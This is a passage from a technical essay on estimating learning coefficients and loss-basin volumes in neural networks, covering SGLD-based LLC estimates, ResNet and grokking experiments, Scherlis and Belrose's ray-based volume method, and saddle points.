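In the first three rows, the length of the run limits the walk far more than the pull does. The pull sets the limit only in the transformer experiment.

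This matters for directions that are only slightly curved. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nβ is about 4,600. With the ResNet18 settings, a direction then needs a curvature of roughly 0.4 to contribute most of its full ½. If the pull were the only limit, a curvature of 0.0002 would be enough for a contribution of ¼.

Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward drift in the recorded losses can mean a serious underestimate, and they recommend running until the losses are flat. But many nearly flat directions, each contributing a little, can produce a drift too slow to notice. A walk can also reach points with lower loss than w*, which pushes the estimate down and can make it negative. For such cases, Lau and colleagues suggest a γ between 1 and 10, smaller steps and a longer run.

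### Tests where the exponent is known

Deep linear networks are the main test case, because Aoyagi's formula gives their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues generated 545 networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. They chose each network's depth, widths and weights at random, and gave each weight matrix a 50% chance of having reduced rank. The inputs were random numbers between −10 and 10, and the labels were each network's own outputs. They used 100,000 examples for the two smallest classes and a million for the rest.

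The estimates follow the theoretical values across the whole range, both at the parameters that generated the data and at parameters that ordinary training reached. Some runs diverged, which is partly why the largest class has only 54 networks. Furman and Lau report the same agreement for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

This is good evidence that the method scales, but these networks are an easy case. The labels contain no noise, so every example's gradient is zero at an exact fit, and the batch noise nearly disappears close to w*. Exactly flat directions contribute nothing however far the walk travels along them, so a short run does no harm if the remaining directions are clearly curved.

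The comparison also uses the global learning coefficient, while the estimator measures a local one. Lau and colleagues don't expect the two to differ much in linear networks, but say they don't know. The two coefficients can differ considerably. For example, if a network has eight layers of width 10, seven with invertible matrices and one with rank 2, the product can move in all 100 directions, so the local exponent is 50, while the global one is 36. A gap of this size is easy to miss on a logarithmic plot that spans several powers of ten. Comparing each estimate with the local exponent at its own w* would be a stricter test.

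A second test compares SGLD with MALA, which uses all the data at every step. The network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 rectified linear units and ten outputs. The datasets ranged from 100 to 100,000 examples, again with noiseless labels. The two samplers gave nearly the same estimates, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets. Because both used the same pull, step size and temperature, the agreement supports the use of small batches. Both estimates could still be far from λ, which is unknown for this network.

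Furman and Lau also tested whether the estimate changes under a symmetry of networks of rectified linear units, in which multiplying one layer's weights by a factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. The estimate stayed constant as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. They rescaled the sampler's steps by hand to match the factor, because the sampler would otherwise have needed prohibitively small steps. If the change of scale were unknown, the sampler would have to estimate the correction.

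### Estimates where the exponent is unknown

For ordinary networks, researchers can only compare estimates with each other. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied one training setting at a time, either the learning rate (0.005 to 0.2), the batch size (16 to 1,024) or the momentum (0 to 0.9), and repeated each run with five random seeds.

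Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish them. An explicit penalty on large weights also lowered the estimates.

The pattern is consistent, but a lower estimate need not mean a lower λ. In a short estimation run, a direction's contribution depends on its curvature, so two minima with the same λ but different Hessians can give different estimates. These training settings could have reduced the curvature, λ or both. Much longer estimation runs would help separate the two, since the contribution of any curved direction should rise towards ½ while that of a flat one stays at zero.

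The estimates are also far below half the number of parameters. They were around 1,000 for a network with 1.9 million parameters trained on handwritten digits. As predicted, they were lower still when Lau and colleagues trained the network with entropy-SGD, an optimizer that directly searches for regions with low local free energy. In this experiment γ was 100 and nβ about 5,500, so any direction with a curvature below 0.018 contributed less than ¼ to the estimate. The figure of 1,000 therefore depends on the sampler settings as well as on the network.

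Cullen and colleagues apply the estimator to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it begins to generalize. They study addition modulo a prime p in networks with one hidden layer and the activation x². They view grokking as a move from a memorizing basin with a higher LLC to a generalizing basin with a lower one. In their experiments, LLC estimates from the training data track the onset of generalization.

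They also derive exponents for these networks. With M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, a generic exact solution has

λ = H(M + N − 1)/2,

as long as H is not too large. Each hidden unit has M + N weights and loses one direction, because multiplying its input weights by a and dividing its output weights by a² changes nothing. For p = 97 and 100 hidden units, M = 194 and N = 97, so λ is 14,500 and d/2 is 14,550. A generic solution is therefore almost regular, and a basin with a much lower exponent has to come from special solutions, for instance ones that use fewer distinct hidden units.

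The dataset is fixed during grokking, so Cullen and colleagues analyse the training loss. A memorizing network is near a minimum of this loss but has a high population loss. They also distinguish which basin is favoured under the Bayesian theory from when training moves between basins, which depends on the optimizer.

### Measuring the volume itself

An estimate of λ leaves out the prefactor. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, instead estimates the volume at a single cut-off. Their method builds on earlier work by Huang and colleagues (2020). From the trained parameters, it follows a ray in a random direction u and uses binary search to find the distance r(u) at which the cost first reaches the cut-off. In d dimensions, the volume inside this boundary is

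volume of the unit ball × average of r(u)^d.

The result is too small for two reasons. The first is that the estimate averages ray lengths raised to the power d, the number of dimensions, so it depends on rare long rays that no practical sample contains. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with 500 half-widths of 1 and 500 of 100. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius 10, the geometric mean of the half-widths. But almost every random direction has a component along many narrow axes, so the typical ray has a length of only 1.41, and the estimate is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude.

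The second problem is the region's shape. Rays from the centre reach only the points that a straight line connects to it without leaving the region. These points form a star domain. When K = ½(ab − 1)², the region is a valley around the hyperbola ab = 1. A ray from (1, 1) along the valley leaves it after a distance of order ε^(1/4), because the hyperbola curves quadratically away from the ray and the valley's width is of order √ε. Integrating over all directions gives the star domain an area of about 13ε^(3/4), while the valley's area within a bounded part of the plane is of order ε^(1/2), so the curvature changes the exponent as well as the prefactor. Between a = ½ and a = 2, the star domain covers about a third of the valley at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 3% at ε = 10⁻⁸.

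Scherlis and Belrose restrict themselves to the star domain and try to reduce the first error by importance sampling. They sample flat directions more often, then divide by a factor to correct for this. To find flat directions in large networks, they use the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores. The estimator remains unbiased, so by Markov's inequality, the chance that it is too large by a factor of 10^k or more is at most 10^(−k). When two versions disagree by millions of orders of magnitude, the larger one is therefore almost certainly closer to the truth. Oddly, on a small network, using the full Hessian hardly improved on sampling directions uniformly, while using only its diagonal helped a great deal.

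They also usually define the loss as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained network's own predictions, which is zero at that network's parameters even if training has not finished. Because many regions have infinite ordinary volume, they measure the region by the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the weights.

### How the volume changes during training

For Pythia 31M, a 31-million-parameter language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random initialization lands within 0.01 nats of the trained model with probability 10^(−360,000,000), or almost 12 orders of magnitude per weight. Since their method tends to underestimate this probability, the true value may be much larger.

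The volume fell rapidly early in training and then more smoothly, which agrees with the paper's prediction that a network takes more information to describe as it learns. But a Gaussian measure also depends on where a region is. Moving a weight from zero to six standard deviations from the centre lowers the density by nearly eight orders of magnitude. Growing weights can therefore reduce the measured volume even if the region keeps its size and shape.

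They also trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. In each pair, one network was "poisoned" with an extra loss term that rewarded bad predictions on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but its volume dropped below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison sets began to diverge sharply. At the end of training, the volumes differed even when measured on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

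### The slope of the ray estimates

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cut-off, the slope of log volume against log cut-off was about d/2 for Pythia, and also for the image classifier between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. This seems to conflict with the much lower LLC estimates. They suggest that the slope may differ because they used the divergence instead of the training loss, or because the Gaussian measure smoothly limits the flat directions.

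The ray method itself would also produce a slope of d/2. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 directions have eigenvalue 1, the other 900 are exactly flat, and volume is measured with a standard Gaussian centred on the minimum. The true volume shrinks like ε^50. But every random ray has a component along the curved directions, so its length is proportional to √ε. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the length is typically 0.045, and the Gaussian density is nearly constant over such a short distance. The estimate is therefore proportional to ε^500 at any realistic number of rays. A measured slope of d/2 shows that the loss is roughly quadratic along the sampled rays, but λ could still be much smaller.

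### Getting the volume and the slope together

With a reliable volume estimate at one tolerance, we could determine which of two basins is larger at that tolerance, but not whether the ranking holds at others. The slope at one tolerance isn't enough to rank them even at that tolerance, as we saw with the two spectra that had an effective exponent of 250.

Thermodynamic integration, which Scherlis and Belrose propose as a slower and potentially more accurate alternative to rays, would provide both. One runs the SGLD sampler at many values of s, starting from s = 0, where the samples come from the prior. Since the derivative of −log Z(s) is the average excess loss,

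−log Z(s) = ∫ λ̂(t) dt/t, with t running from 0 to s,

where λ̂(t) is the ideal exponent estimate at weight t. The curve λ̂(t) gives the slopes and the area under it, on a logarithmic axis, gives the volume. Small errors accumulate, though. If λ̂ is 1,000 and consistently 1% too high while t grows by a factor of 22,000, the logarithm of the volume is off by 100, which is 43 orders of magnitude.

Another option is to estimate dV/dε, which physicists call the density of states, by lowering the tolerance in stages and recording what fraction of the current samples stays within each new tolerance. When λ = 1,000, halving the tolerance would leave only 2^(−1,000) of the samples, but lowering it by 0.1% leaves about 37%. Going from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ in steps of that size takes about 4,600 stages. At each stage, the sampler has to explore the remaining set properly, which is as hard as it is for SGLD.

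### Saddle points

The LLC is defined at a minimum, but training can spend a long time near saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. For example, if L = x² − y² on the square where x and y range from −1 to 1, the points with L < ε include the whole region where |x| < |y|, which is half the square. Their area tends to 2 as ε → 0, so there is no positive exponent.

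Levine poses the problem of finding a suitable replacement. In his setting, a deep linear network learns the components of the true map one at a time, pausing near a saddle before each new one. He asks whether some local invariant increases in steps as the loss falls. One candidate he mentions is a two-sided exponent, which comes from the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For x² − y², this area is about 2ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1 and the multiplicity is 2.

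This candidate can never exceed 1 at a saddle. Any neighbourhood of the saddle contains a small ball where the loss is higher than at the saddle and another where it is lower. Every line from one ball to the other crosses the saddle's loss level. Because the slope of the loss is bounded, each line stays within ε of that level over a length at least proportional to ε. Adding up these lengths over a bundle of parallel lines gives a volume at least proportional to ε.

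In a two-layer linear network, the exponent is exactly 1 at each of these saddles. A component of strength q that the network has not yet learned adds a term −qab to the loss, where a and b are one weight direction from each layer. A product of this kind also rules out exponents below 1. For the network of width 10 with true rank 2, the two-sided exponent would be 1 at both saddles on the way to the final minimum and at least 42 at the minimum itself. The two-sided exponent therefore doesn't produce the staircase Levine has in mind, at least for two layers.

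The SGLD estimator can run at any parameter, and Levine suggests trying it along such a path as a first check. Furman and Lau had already done this with a modified estimator. They trained deep linear networks from small initial weights, and the estimate rose each time the loss dropped to a new plateau. But at a saddle, the result depends on how long the sampler runs. If the pull is negligible, a direction of curvature −g contributes −½(e^(nβgηT) − 1) after T steps, which is close to zero for a short run and grows exponentially in magnitude for a long one.
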